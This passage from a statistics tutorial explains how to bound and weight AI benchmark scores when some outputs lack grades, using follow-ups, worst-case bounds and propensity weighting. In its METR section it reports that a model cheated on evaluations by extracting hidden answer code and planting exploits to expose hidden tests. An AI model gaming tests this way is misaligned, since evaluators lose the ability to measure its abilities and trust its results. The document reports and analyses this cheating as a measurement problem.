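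The follow-up also provides evidence on whether the grades are missing at random (MAR), which the original 815 grades couldn't do. If the ungraded answers of each type were as accurate as the graded ones, about 56% of them would be correct, but the expert found that 40% were. The difference is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance, and a correction based only on prompt type would leave the score too high.

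### How many to follow up

The table shows how precision changes with the number of hand grades, assuming that 40% of the ungraded answers are correct and that an expert takes 15 minutes to grade each one. The third column applies if the score should describe only these 1,000 outputs. The last column applies if the outputs are a random sample of the deployment distribution.

| Answers graded by hand | Expert time | Standard error, these 1,000 outputs | Standard error, deployment |
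|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 hours | 1.9 points | 2.4 points |
| 60 | 15 hours | 1.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 25 hours | 0.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 185 | 46 hours | 0 | 1.5 points |

When the score is meant to describe deployment, grading the last 125 answers by hand takes 31 hours and reduces the standard error by only 0.3 points. The money might be better spent on new prompts. Hansen and Hurwitz showed that, for a given budget, the best share of ungraded outputs to follow up is inversely proportional to the square root of the relative cost of a follow-up. If a hand grade costs ten times as much as producing and grading one output in the first round, the best number to follow up is about 69 of the 185, and if it costs a hundred times as much, about 22.

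A small follow-up can correct nonresponse bias in a large survey. *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (Smith, 2009) describes a survey mailed to about 100,000 nurses in California and 65,000 in Pennsylvania. Only 27% replied in California and 39% in Pennsylvania. The researchers then drew 1,300 nonrespondents at random and offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and 91% answered. In California, men made up 6.0% of the original respondents and 10.6% of those in the follow-up. The combined estimate was 9.4%, and its total error, counting both bias and chance, was less than a third of the original survey's.

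For some questions, the follow-up made the estimate worse. Nurses in both groups rated their hospitals about the same, so there was no bias to remove, and the small second sample only added noise, which more than quadrupled the total error. Smith points out that nobody could have known this without doing the follow-up. In the running example, the follow-up reduces total error if graded and ungraded accuracy differ by more than about 4 points, and the observed gap is 34.

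### When some follow-ups fail too

Hansen and Hurwitz assumed that everyone in the follow-up would respond, but an expert may be unable to grade some answers, for example because a question is ambiguous. Dropping these answers would repeat, on a smaller scale, the mistake of ignoring ungraded outputs.

Coppock and colleagues instead calculate the score twice, giving the answers that are still ungraded the lowest possible grade and then the highest. Suppose the expert could grade 54 of the 60 answers and found 22 correct. If the other six are all wrong, the follow-up mean is 22/60, and the overall score is 67.5%. If all six are right, the follow-up mean is 28/60, and the score is 69.3%. The range is 1.85 points wide, which is the share of outputs originally ungraded (18.5%) times the share of follow-up answers the expert couldn't grade (10%). Without follow-up, the worst-case bounds would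 span 18.5 points.

This range doesn't account for sampling error. A 95% confidence interval calculated by Coppock and colleagues' method runs from about 64.5% to 72.3%. It extends 1.68 standard errors beyond each end of the range instead of the usual 1.96, because the true score can't be at both ends at once. A larger first sample would narrow the interval but not the range. To narrow the range, the evaluator has to settle more of the failed follow-ups, perhaps with a second expert.

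In their own experiment on how news articles affect perceptions of political polarization, 536 of 1,980 people didn't complete the second survey. Worst-case bounds put the effect between −1.54 and 1.71 on a scale from 0 to 6, a range too wide to be of much use. The researchers drew 100 of those 536 people at random and offered them $4 instead of $1, and 72 responded. Their answers narrowed the bounds to between −0.34 and 0.57. This still didn't show whether the article had any effect, but it ruled out a large one.

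An evaluator who finds the worst case too pessimistic can apply it to only some of the failed follow-ups and assume the rest resemble the successful ones. In the running example, applying it to half of the failed follow-ups narrows the range to between 67.9% and 68.8%. In the polarization experiment, the original result was significant at the 10% level, but lost significance when the worst case was applied to just 7% of the failed follow-ups.

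The method also assumes that an answer would get the same grade in either round, which Coppock and colleagues call outcome stability. A survey can violate this assumption because people may answer differently when offered more money or asked later. Stored AI outputs don't change, but the expert may apply a different grading standard from the original graders. If the expert is stricter, the follow-up will make the ungraded answers look worse than they are. The evaluator can check for this by mixing some already graded answers into the expert's pile without labeling them.

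## Bounding the score without assuming anything about the missing grades

A follow-up isn't always possible, especially for people checking someone else's published score. But anyone who knows how many outputs were correct, incorrect and ungraded can calculate the lowest and highest scores the missing grades could produce.

### Deriving the bounds

The bias identity gives the true mean in terms of the ungraded share *m*/*n*, the graded mean *G* and the ungraded mean *U*. The evaluator knows all of these except *U*, which must lie between 0 and 1 if each output scores 0 or 1. Setting every missing grade to 0 gives the lowest possible true mean, and setting every missing grade to 1 gives the highest:

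Lowest = (1 − *m*/*n*) × *G*

Highest = (1 − *m*/*n*) × *G* + *m*/*n*

The worst-case bounds come from counting every ungraded output as incorrect, then counting every one as correct. In the running example, 607 of the 1,000 outputs were graded correct and 185 have no grade, so the lowest possible score is 607/1,000, or 60.7%, and the highest is 792/1,000, or 79.2%. The range is 18.5 points wide, which equals the ungraded share. Every score in between matches some possible set of grades for the 185 outputs, so the data alone can't rule any of them out.

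The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind in papers such as *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990). *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) derives them for this case, the mean of a score between 0 and 1 when the missing scores could take any value in that range.

The same calculation works for each prompt type. Routine accuracy lies between 76.0% (532/700) and 81.0% (567/700), and science accuracy between 25.0% (75/300) and 75.0% (225/300). The science range is so wide that it is almost useless on its own. But even if every ungraded routine answer is wrong and every ungraded science answer is right, routine accuracy is still one percentage point higher. We can therefore conclude that the system was more accurate on routine prompts in this run without assuming anything about the missing grades.

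The bounds also depend on what the score is meant to measure. If the 100 prompts that the model didn't complete itself count as failures, 185 of 1,100 grades are missing, and the bounds are 55.2% to 72.0%. If the score is meant to measure how the model would have done had it completed every prompt, those 100 grades are missing too, which makes 285, and the upper bound rises to 81.1%.

Scores on other scales work the same way. For a quality rating from 1 to 10, the width is the ungraded share times nine points. A quantity such as the cost of a task has no maximum to fill in for the missing values, so its average has no upper bound.

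### Adding sampling error

The bounds are exact for these 1,000 outputs. If the score should describe the deployment distribution and the outputs are a random sample from it, another sample would give slightly different bounds. Horowitz and Manski developed confidence intervals that cover the whole range between the true bounds with a chosen probability. Imbens and Manski proposed a narrower interval that covers the true score with that probability. Evaluators usually want the narrower interval because they want to know where the score lies.

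Let *L* and *H* be the lower and upper bounds. Each is an ordinary proportion, so its standard error is the usual one:

SE(*L*) = √(*L*(1 − *L*)/*n*)  and  SE(*H*) = √(*H*(1 − *H*)/*n*)

The interval runs from *L* − *c* × SE(*L*) to *H* + *c* × SE(*H*). For 95% confidence, the multiplier *c* solves

Φ(*c* + (*H* − *L*)/SE) − Φ(−*c*) = 0.95

where SE is the larger of the two standard errors and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

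When the range is wide, *c* is 1.645 instead of the usual 1.96, because the true score can be close to only one end of the range. If it is close to the lower end, the interval can miss it by starting too high, but there is practically no chance that the interval will end too low. The whole 5% risk of error can therefore go to one end.

This reasoning fails when very few grades are missing, because the true score is then close to both ends of the range. Imbens and Manski show that an interval with a fixed multiplier of 1.645 would then cover the true score only about 90% of the time. It would also be narrower than the standard interval for complete data, so losing a few grades would seem to make the result more precise. The equation for *c* prevents this by raising the multiplier to 1.96 as the range shrinks to zero. In the follow-up example with six answers the expert couldn't grade, the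 range was about one standard error wide, so the multiplier was 1.68.

In the running example, the standard errors are 1.5 and 1.3 points, and the 95% interval runs from 58.2% to 81.3%. An interval covering the whole range would run from 57.7% to 81.7%, so the choice between the two matters little here. The next table shows how the narrower interval changes as the run grows and the proportions stay the same.

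| Outputs | 95% interval for the true score | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.7% to 85.9% | 33 points |
| 1,000 | 58.2% to 81.3% | 23 points |
| 10,000 | 59.9% to 79.9% | 20 points |
| 100,000 | 60.4% to 79.4% | 19 points |

A hundred times as many outputs removes nearly all the sampling error, but the width never falls below 18.5 points.

*More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2007) shows that Imbens and Manski's most general result relies on an unstated condition, that the data allow an unusually precise estimate of a secondary quantity. For missing grades, that quantity is the ungraded share, which a sample estimates very precisely when the share is close to zero. Imbens and Manski check the missing-data case separately, so an evaluator can use their formula when the score is an ordinary percentage. More complicated bounds may need one of Stoye's alternatives.

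### Claude Fable 5.1 on two benchmarks

Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5.1 with and without credit for help from its fallback models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For two benchmarks, it also published the number of tasks on which a fallback helped. These figures are enough to bound the score Fable 5.1 would have earned alone if nothing had blocked it.

One of the two benchmarks is SRE Bench (short for software reverse engineering). An AI agent gets a binary, a compiled program without its source code, and has to work out what the program does. Each of the 262 binaries has six tasks, and the agent must complete all six to solve it (Vals AI, *SRE Bench*, 2026). The other is Terminal-Bench 2.1, the test of coding agents. The table converts Vals AI's percentages to counts.

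| | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 262 | 267 |
| Fallback-assisted | 195 (74.4%) | 23 (8.6%) |
| Solved, assisted or not | 60 (22.9%) | 227 (85.0%) |
| Solved without assistance | 28 (10.7%) | 211 (79.0%) |
| Complete-case mean | 28/67 (41.8%) | 211/244 (86.5%) |
| Worst-case bounds | 10.7% to 85.1% | 79.0% to 87.6% |

On Terminal-Bench, the bounds are narrow enough to say that Fable 5.1 solves roughly four fifths or more of the tasks. On SRE Bench, they are so wide that the model could be poor or excellent at reverse engineering. Using 41.8% as a compromise assumes that the 195 assisted binaries are like the other 67. A customer who uses the product with these fallbacks doesn't need bounds, because the 22.9% score covers all of the product's output.

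If we treat each task as an independent draw, the Imbens-Manski interval is 74.9% to 91.0% for Terminal-Bench and 7.5% to 88.7% for SRE Bench. Sampling error accounts for about half the interval's width on Terminal-Bench, so more tasks would narrow it. On SRE Bench, sampling error accounts for less than a tenth of the width, but that share is an underestimate because the 262 binaries are variants of only 19 programs and so are not independent.

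The word "assisted" affects how to read the SRE Bench figures. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the benchmark, reports an average of 173 model calls per binary for Fable 5.1. A run may count as assisted even if a fallback took over for only a few of those calls. The bounds remain valid because they treat every assisted run as unknown, but the lower bound may understate Fable 5.1's performance.

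Some runs also apparently produced nothing to grade. Spence and colleagues also report 60 solved binaries for Fable 5.1, but out of 223 with a gradable result, or 26.9%. The matching count suggests that these are the same runs, fallbacks included. If so, 39 runs ended in a refusal or overran the context window, and Vals AI scored them as zero. Neither source reports how many of the 39 were among the 67 unassisted runs. The complete-case mean is 41.8% (28 of 67) if none were, but 100% (28 of 28) if all were. Any unassisted refusals would also count as missing, which would push the upper bound above 85.1%.

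For the Vals Index and two legal benchmarks, Vals AI gives both scores but not the number of assisted tasks. The lower score is still the lower bound (66.85% for the index), but readers can't calculate the upper bound without that number.

### Narrowing the range with a stated assumption

An evaluator can narrow the range by adding an assumption, as long as they state it with the published result. The running example shows how much each assumption narrows the range.

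| Assumption about the ungraded answers | Possible scores |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7% to 79.2% |
| No more accurate than graded answers of the same type | 60.7% to 71.0% |
| Within 20 points of graded answers of the same type | 67.3% to 74.7% |
| Exactly as accurate as graded answers of the same type | 71.0% |

The assumption in the second row doesn't specify how much worse the ungraded answers are, but it is enough to rule out the complete-case mean of 74.5%. The missing-at-random assumption in the last row reduces the range to a single number. Another way to get a single number is to use a shadow variable, a feature that predicts the grade but doesn't separately affect whether an output gets one.

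For SRE Bench, a natural assumption is that Fable 5.1 would have solved every binary that the assisted runs solved, since it is supposed to be stronger than its fallbacks. This adds 32 binaries to the 28 that Fable 5.1 solved alone and raises the lower bound from 10.7% to 22.9%. The upper bound stays at 85.1%.

Results from other runs can be used to test this. When Opus 5 ran the benchmark by itself, it solved 32 binaries. Vals AI's breakdown implies that 24 of these were network protocols, four were file formats and four were firmware. It solved no games or malware. The assisted runs also solved 32, which may be a coincidence, but the breakdown shows which kinds of binary Opus 5 could have contributed.

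Spence and colleagues also report tests in which the developers switched off the cyber safeguards and removed the budget limits. In those tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 solved 97% to 100% of its attempts on protocols and file formats, whatever programming language the binary was compiled from, and every attempt on firmware. If Mythos 5.1 is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, just as Mythos 5 was Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, the model almost never fails on the kinds of binary that Opus 5 can solve. Even if it missed one of the 32, the lower bound would be 22.5%.

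The evidence isn't conclusive, because Mythos 5.1 ran in Claude Code with no budget limit, while the public runs used a simpler harness and stopped after 500 steps or six hours. The public firmware results also give some reason to doubt the assumption, since Fable 5.1 averaged 1.67 tasks out of six and Opus 5 averaged 4.67. But the benchmark has only six firmware binaries, and even if the assumption failed for all of them, the lower bound would still be at least 20.6%. A lower bound of about 20% therefore seems safe.

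Mythos 5.1 solved 53.3% of its attempts overall, or 53.9% after Anthropic added a sentence to the prompt explaining how the malware tasks are graded. Both figures fall inside the bounds and well above the complete-case mean of 41.8%. If we assume that Fable 5.1 in the public setup couldn't score higher than Mythos 5.1 without limits, 53.9% becomes an upper bound and the range narrows to 22.9% to 53.9%. This assumption is less well supported than the one about the fallbacks, because harnesses differ in more than their limits and nobody outside Anthropic can confirm how similar the two models are.

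OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 149 of the 181 binaries with a gradable public result, or 82.3%, and Spence and colleagues warn against reading this as a success rate over all 262. Counting the other 81 runs, mostly refusals, as all failures or all successes gives bounds of 56.9% and 87.8%. Those 81 include all 64 games and all six firmware binaries. In the tests without safeguards, Astra at its highest effort setting solved about 68% of its attempts on games, compared with 94% on protocols, file formats and malware. The refusals therefore removed games, Astra's weakest domain, from the graded results. If Astra would have solved the missing games and firmware at the rates from the tests without safeguards, and the other 11 binaries at 82.3%, its score over all 262 would be about 79%.

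Astra scored 88.0% overall in the unrestricted tests, slightly above the upper bound from the public runs. This is possible because the upper bound counts every missing result as a success but leaves the 32 graded failures unchanged. A different harness with no budget limit can turn some of those failures into successes. Worst-case bounds cover every possible value of the missing grades, but only for the setup that produced the observed grades.

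### A small effect with 7% of responses missing

Worst-case filling also works for results more complicated than a percentage correct. In the study of whether earlier verdicts sway a model's next one, the parser couldn't read 7.09% of the responses. The measured shift was about five percentage points, or −0.17 when Temkit divided it by the spread across cases. Because the effect is so small, the missing responses could change it substantially.

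The missing responses weren't spread evenly either. The parser failed on 9.71% of responses when the model saw no earlier verdicts, 6.29% after a run of mostly "no" verdicts, and 7.38% after mostly "yes". Leaving out Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models with the most unreadable answers, didn't change the −0.17. The result therefore doesn't depend on that model, but this check doesn't show what the verdicts in the unreadable answers would have been.

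Temkit therefore filled in every unreadable response with whichever verdict would shrink the effect most, then with whichever would enlarge it most. The effect ranged from −0.03 to −0.32. Even in the worst case there is still a small shift, but the largest possible shift is nearly twice the reported figure. The range is wide partly because the effect is a difference between two conditions, and both have missing grades. Bounds on the difference between two models widen for the same reason.

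Temkit appears to swap its descriptions of the two filling rules. The effect is the share of a given verdict after the history minus its share without one. Because this difference is negative, raising the share without history moves it further from zero, but Temkit describes that rule as the one that shrinks the effect. The mistake affects only the labels and doesn't change the range.

Worst-case bounds take existing grades as correct, so they would not have revealed an earlier grading error in the study. Temkit's first parser had 12 patterns for "no" and 10 for "yes", and the "no" patterns were broader. It also checked for "no" first, so it usually graded a hedged answer that contained both as "no". Temkit replaced it with a parser that treats the two verdicts alike, which changed 1,643 wrong grades from "no" to "yes". On the 75,898 responses collected by then, the effect grew from −0.14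 to −0.17.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the missing long tasks

The nonprofit METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

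The outcome of a run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which is right if the score should measure how the model behaves under the rules. If it should measure what the model could do honestly, the first and last rows are roughly the worst-case bounds. They are more than 20 times apart because a time horizon has no maximum. A few missing grades can change an exam score only by their share of the exam, but a few extra successes on the longest tasks can raise a time horizon almost without limit.

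Dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. A strong model completes nearly all the short tasks, so most of the information about its time horizon comes from tasks near or beyond that length. Without them, the estimate depends on extending the trend from shorter tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

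METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. But it used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol is probably not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. Using Mythos 5.1 to narrow the range for Fable 5.1 relies on outside evidence in a similar way. Readers who doubt that the trend still holds can reject METR's conclusion without disputing its data.

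### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

A range from 10.7% to 85.1% can seem too wide to answer the question. It also treats implausible cases the same as plausible ones. In the running example, the 79.2% upper bound requires all 150 ungraded science answers to be correct, although only half of the graded ones are. A developer could also use a wide range to dismiss an unwelcome score.

These are good reasons to publish a best estimate and its assumptions too, but not to leave out the bounds. The 41.8% for Fable 5.1 comes from the same counts as the range of 10.7% to 85.1%. It is more precise only because it relies on an assumption about the 195 assisted binaries, and the evidence from Mythos 5.1 suggests that assumption was wrong. Publishing both lets readers see how much the estimate depends on the assumption.

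Wide bounds can also settle a decision. Suppose three customers are considering the system in the running example, and each has a minimum accuracy.

| Minimum accuracy | Worst-case bounds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | Entirely above it | Accept |
| 70% | On both sides of it | Depends on the ungraded answers |
| 85% | Entirely below it | Reject |

Sampling error doesn't change these results, since the 95% interval runs from 58.2% to 81.3%. Only the second customer needs to know more about the missing grades. To score 70%, the system would need at least 93 of the 185 ungraded answers to be correct, or just over half. The expert who graded 60 of them found 40% correct, so the system probably scores below 70%.

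When the minimum falls inside the range, the evaluator should spend the remaining budget on grading those answers, not on running more prompts.

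## Weighting graded outputs to stand for the ungraded

Without further assumptions, the true score in the running example could be anywhere from 60.7% to 79.2%. To get a single number, an evaluator has to assume something about the 185 ungraded answers, usually that they resemble graded answers with the same recorded features. Inverse-propensity weighting uses this assumption to estimate the score, counting each graded answer once for itself and giving it extra weight to represent similar ungraded answers.

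### The estimator and its two assumptions

Let *y* be an output's grade and *p* its response propensity, the probability that it gets graded. The estimate adds up *y*/*p* over the graded outputs and divides by the number of all outputs:

Estimate = (1/*n*) × Σ *y*/*p*

An output with a one-in-four chance of getting a grade has a weight of 4. If the grading were repeated many times, this output would enter the sum a quarter of the time and add four times its grade whenever it did, so on average it would add its grade. The same holds for every output, so the estimate is right on average.

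This reasoning assumes that grades are missing at random (MAR), meaning that right and wrong answers with the same features are equally likely to be graded. It also assumes positivity, meaning that every output has some chance of being graded. An output with no chance of being graded never enters the sum, whatever the weights.

Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator when the researcher has set the probabilities. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, recommend that evaluators draw the outputs to grade at random with known probabilities. They show the bias from averaging without weights using PRISM, a data set in which users rated every response they got from language models. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others, then took the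 unweighted average of the ratings. Larger samples didn't remove the bias, and the 95% confidence intervals covered the true value much less than 95% of the time.

Weights could have corrected these samples, because the draw favored rejected responses by a known amount. When refusals, parser failures or user feedback determine which outputs get graded, nobody sets the probability that an output is graded, so the evaluator has to estimate it.

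### Weighting classes

The simplest way to estimate an output's propensity is to sort all outputs into classes and take the share of its class that has been graded. Each graded output then gets a weight equal to the number of outputs in its class divided by the number graded in that class. In the running example, the classes are the two prompt types.

| Prompt type | Outputs | Graded | Weight | Correct among graded | Weighted correct |
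|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 665 | 700/665 = 1.05 | 532 | 560 |
| Science | 300 | 150 | 300/150 = 2.00 | 75 | 150 |
| All | 1,000 | 815 | | 607 | 710 |

Weighting lowers the estimate from 74.5% to 71.0%, which removes the 3.5 points of error caused by having too few science answers among the graded ones. The other 2.9 points of error remain because the missing-at-random (MAR) assumption does not hold.

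The error left after weighting can be much larger with user feedback. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* tested weighting by topic on 20,000 model responses, using GPT-4's scores as the true grades and simulating which users left feedback. When feedback rates depended only on the topic, the weighted estimate was off by 0.2 points and the raw average by 2.5. When unhappy users were also up to ten times as likely to respond, the true figure was 62.5%, but the weighted estimate was 37.9% and the raw average was 26.2%.

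### The price in variance

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because a few outputs have more influence on it. Kish's effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of equally weighted grades:

Effective sample size = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

In the running example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,337, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,337, or about 748. The 815 weighted grades give about as much precision as 748 unweighted ones, which implies that weighting raises the variance by 9%.

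The actual increase is larger than Kish's formula predicts. The standard error for the deployment score rises from 1.5 to 1.7 points, a 23% increase in variance. The formula assumes that all grades are equally variable, but the science grades, which have the larger weights, split evenly between right and wrong and so vary more than the routine ones. Weighting is still worthwhile here if MAR holds, because it reduces the typical total error, counting both bias and chance, from 3.8 points to 1.7.

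A high effective sample size doesn't mean the weights removed the bias. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, weighting reduced the effective sample size by only 8% but left most of the bias in place.

### Choosing the features

Weighting on a feature can reduce bias only if the feature predicts both the grade and whether an output gets one. In *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, Little and Vartivarian (2005) worked out what happens when a feature predicts only one of these or neither.

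| | Feature unrelated to the grade | Feature predicts the grade |
|---|---|---|
| **Unrelated to getting graded** | Little effect | Lower variance |
| **Predicts getting graded** | Higher variance, same bias | Lower bias, usually lower variance |

The bottom left cell is the one to avoid. Suppose an evaluator splits 1,000 answers at random between two graders. One grades 450 of her 500, and the other grades 100 of his 500 before leaving the project. Each finds 70% correct. The assigned grader strongly predicts whether an answer has a grade but is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

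| | Unweighted | Weighted by grader |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 and 1 | 1.11 and 5 |
| Estimate | 70% | 70% |
| Effective sample size | 550 | 327 |
| Standard error | 2.0 points | 2.5 points |

Weighting by grader loses the equivalent of 223 grades without correcting any bias. In one of Little and Vartivarian's simulations, with 400 people and a 52% response rate, weighting on a feature of this kind raised the typical error from 1.07 to 1.66 on a quantity with a mean of 26.4. When the feature strongly predicted both the response and the answer, weighting cut the error from 7.02 to 1.06.

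Their strong predictors explained about half or more of the variation in the outcome. In the running example, prompt type explains only about 7% of the variation in grades, so weighting raised the variance even though prompt type predicts both the grade and whether an output is graded.

Little and Vartivarian conclude that a weighting variable should, most importantly, predict the outcome and, second, predict nonresponse. In an AI evaluation, other models' results on the same prompt are often a good choice, because they measure difficulty and are available even when the model under test refused. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote benchmark prompts in different writing styles and used this approach to account for prompts that produced no usable rewrite. It averaged each original prompt's score across all the models, sorted the prompts into ten difficulty groups, and weighted each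 group by its share of the original benchmark. Averaging across models keeps a prompt from being rated hard just because one model does badly on it.

The best features to weight by can differ between scores. If prompt type predicts accuracy but not politeness, weighting by prompt type will make the politeness score noisier without making it less biased. Little and Vartivarian suggest weighting an outcome only when doing so lowers its estimated total error. Evaluators then have to explain to readers why two scores from the same run use different weights.

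Weighting can be useless if it leaves out an important feature, however large the sample. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) simulated a model that predicts heart disease from electrocardiograms when only some patients get a diagnostic test. Testing depended on two factors, and training the model with weights based on only one made no difference, even with almost 19,000 tested patients. Weights based on both brought the model's ability to rank patients by risk back above chance. The second factor was known because it was built into the simulation, but an evaluator may not know that such a factor exists.

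### Many features: regression, calibration and raking

Classes become too small when there are many features. Ten topics, three harnesses, four length bands and five models make 600 classes, and many would contain no graded outputs. The evaluator can instead estimate propensities with a logistic regression and weight each graded output by one divided by its propensity. Little and Vartivarian describe a variant that groups outputs with similar fitted propensities into classes. This makes the result less sensitive to the exact propensities, which matters most when they are close to zero.

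Calibration skips the model of who gets graded. It looks for weights that make the graded outputs match known totals, such as 300 science outputs, while staying as close as possible to the starting weights. Deville and Särndal (1990), in *Calibration estimators and generalized raking techniques in survey sampling*, developed this family of methods. *Incorporating auxiliary information to increase sampling precision* gives the general solution:

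*w* = *d* × *F*(*xλ*)

Here *d* is the starting weight, *x* is the list of features, and *λ* is a set of constants chosen so that the totals match. The linear method uses *F*(*u*) = 1 + *u*, which is easy to solve but can produce negative weights. Raking uses *F*(*u*) = exp(*u*), which keeps every weight positive.

Raking can also be done by hand, one feature at a time. Suppose the evaluator in the running example also knows that 600 of the 1,000 answers are short and 400 are long. The evaluator first adjusts the weights on the graded outputs to match the prompt types, then adjusts the resulting weights to match the lengths, and repeats both steps until both features match.

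| Type and length | Graded | After matching type | After matching length | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, short | 465 | 489.5 | 481.9 | 1.04 |
| Routine, long | 200 | 210.5 | 215.6 | 1.08 |
| Science, short | 60 | 120.0 | 118.1 | 1.95 |
| Science, long | 90 | 180.0 | 184.4 | 2.03 |

After the second pass, the routine outputs add up to 697.5 instead of 700, and a few more passes remove the difference. With only two features, an evaluator whose log has the count for each of the four combinations should use those counts directly. Raking is more useful when some combinations contain too few graded outputs or when only separate totals are available, as when a developer publishes its traffic by topic and by language but not by both together. Raking matches only the totals for each feature, so it can still mislead if one combination, such as long science answers, is especially likely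 to go ungraded.

*Joint calibration estimators for totals and quantiles* describes an extension that also matches quantiles, so the weighted graded outputs could have the same median length as the full set.

### Trimming extreme weights

An output with an estimated propensity of 0.01 has a weight of 100. In a run of 1,000 outputs, that single grade can move the score by 10 points. Evaluators can limit this by capping the weights, which is called trimming. Trimming makes the estimate more stable but brings back some of the bias, because the outputs that the capped grades stood for now count for less than their share of the score.

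In the running example, capping the weights at 1.5 would raise the effective sample size from 748 to 796, but it would also raise the score from 71.0% to 72.7%, undoing almost half of the correction. The gain in effective sample size is too small to justify the added bias when the largest weight is only 2, though a cap may well reduce the total error when the largest weight is 100. The evaluator should choose the cap before seeing the scores and report the result with and without it. If the two results differ a lot, a few outputs largely determine the estimate, and grading more outputs like them would help more than a better cap.

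### Weighting towards deployment traffic

The weights described so far make the graded outputs represent the whole benchmark, while a different set of weights can make the benchmark represent real use. They are easy to confuse because both multiply grades by a ratio of shares, but even a fully graded benchmark can have a mix of prompts that differs from real use.

Suppose that 90% of a product's traffic is routine and 10% is science, while the benchmark in the running example is 70% routine and 30% science. The evaluator first computes the nonresponse weights, then multiplies each one by the prompt type's share of the traffic divided by its share of the benchmark. This factor is 0.9/0.7 for routine outputs and 0.1/0.3 for science outputs.

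| Weights applied | Routine | Science | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 74.5% |
| Nonresponse only | 1.05 | 2.00 | 71.0% |
| Deployment only | 1.29 | 0.33 | 78.3% |
| Both | 1.35 | 0.67 | 77.0% |

The deployment weights alone give too high a score because science answers are still underrepresented among the grades. Here both steps use the same classes, so the evaluator could get 77.0% by weighting the graded outputs directly to the traffic shares. The steps need to be separate when they use different features, for example if the chance of getting a grade depends on answer length but the traffic data cover only topics.

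If the evaluator also selected outputs for grading with unequal probabilities, each output's weight has a third factor, one divided by its selection probability, which is applied before the other two. Survey researchers often use these selection weights to calculate response rates as well. According to *Nonresponse adjustments with misspecified models in stratified designs*, weighting the response rates doesn't remove nonresponse bias if the classes describe the response process incorrectly.

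Weighting towards deployment also requires the model to be as accurate on a benchmark prompt as on a real prompt with the same features. This assumption may be harder to defend than MAR. Science questions in a benchmark are often exam questions, while users may mostly ask for help with homework, and weighting by the topic "science" can't correct for that difference.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* combines the two corrections in one formula and tests them on hospital records, with prediction models instead of language models. Its simulations estimate the error of a model trained at one hospital when it is used at others with different patients, and make older patients less likely to have a recorded outcome. Correcting only for the missing outcomes or only for the change in patients left the estimates biased. Multiplying the two estimated weights also did poorly, because errors in either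 weight carry over into the result. A doubly robust estimator, which also predicts the missing outcomes, had the least bias in the hospitals with different patients. The multiplication in the table above is safer because it uses two large classes and traffic shares that are assumed to be known.

Changing the mix of prompts doesn't always change which model comes first. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) weighted the results of 15 models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, in three ways: equally by subject, by the number of questions in each subject, and with double weight on 23 quantitative and scientific subjects. The scores changed, but the models stayed in the same order. A customer who only wanted the best of these models could have used any of the three weightings, but one who needed a minimum accuracy would have had to choose the right one. Rankings are more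 likely to change if the models have different strengths.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes publishing deployment-weighted scores for a few typical settings alongside the usual average. This would suit a benchmark whose readers have different traffic, such as hospitals and software companies. The paper also points out that Chatbot Arena, where visitors submit their own prompts and vote on the answers, reflects those visitors, so its results also need weighting to describe another product's users.

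### Topics with no graded outputs

Weighting fails when a topic has no grades. Suppose 50 of the 300 science answers in the running example are about viruses, and no available grader is qualified to judge them. All 150 graded science answers are then about other subjects, but the weight of 2 makes them stand for the virus answers too. The 71.0% estimate therefore assumes, without evidence from any virus answer, that the system is right about viruses half the time. A filter that blocks every question about viruses would leave the same gap.

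The evaluator can instead weight only where there are grades. The other 250 science answers have 150 grades, so each gets a weight of 250/150, or 1.67. The estimated score on the 950 outputs outside virology is

(700 × 0.80 + 250 × 0.50) / 950 = 72.1%

This score can be published as it is, with a note that it excludes virology, which makes up 5% of the outputs. If the score has to cover everything, counting the 50 virology outputs as all wrong and then as all right gives a range from 68.5% to 73.5%. This range is much narrower than the worst-case bounds because it applies the worst case to 50 outputs instead of 185, but it relies on MAR for the other 135.

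Grading only a few answers is not much better than grading none. If someone graded two of the virus answers, each would have a weight of 25. The overall estimate would be 68.5% if both were wrong and 73.5% if both were right. Those are the two ends of the same range, but either estimate would look like an ordinary result. LatchBio's test of Claude Fable 5.1 on TxBench-PP was close to this case, since each of the 7 answers would have had to stand for about 14 tasks.

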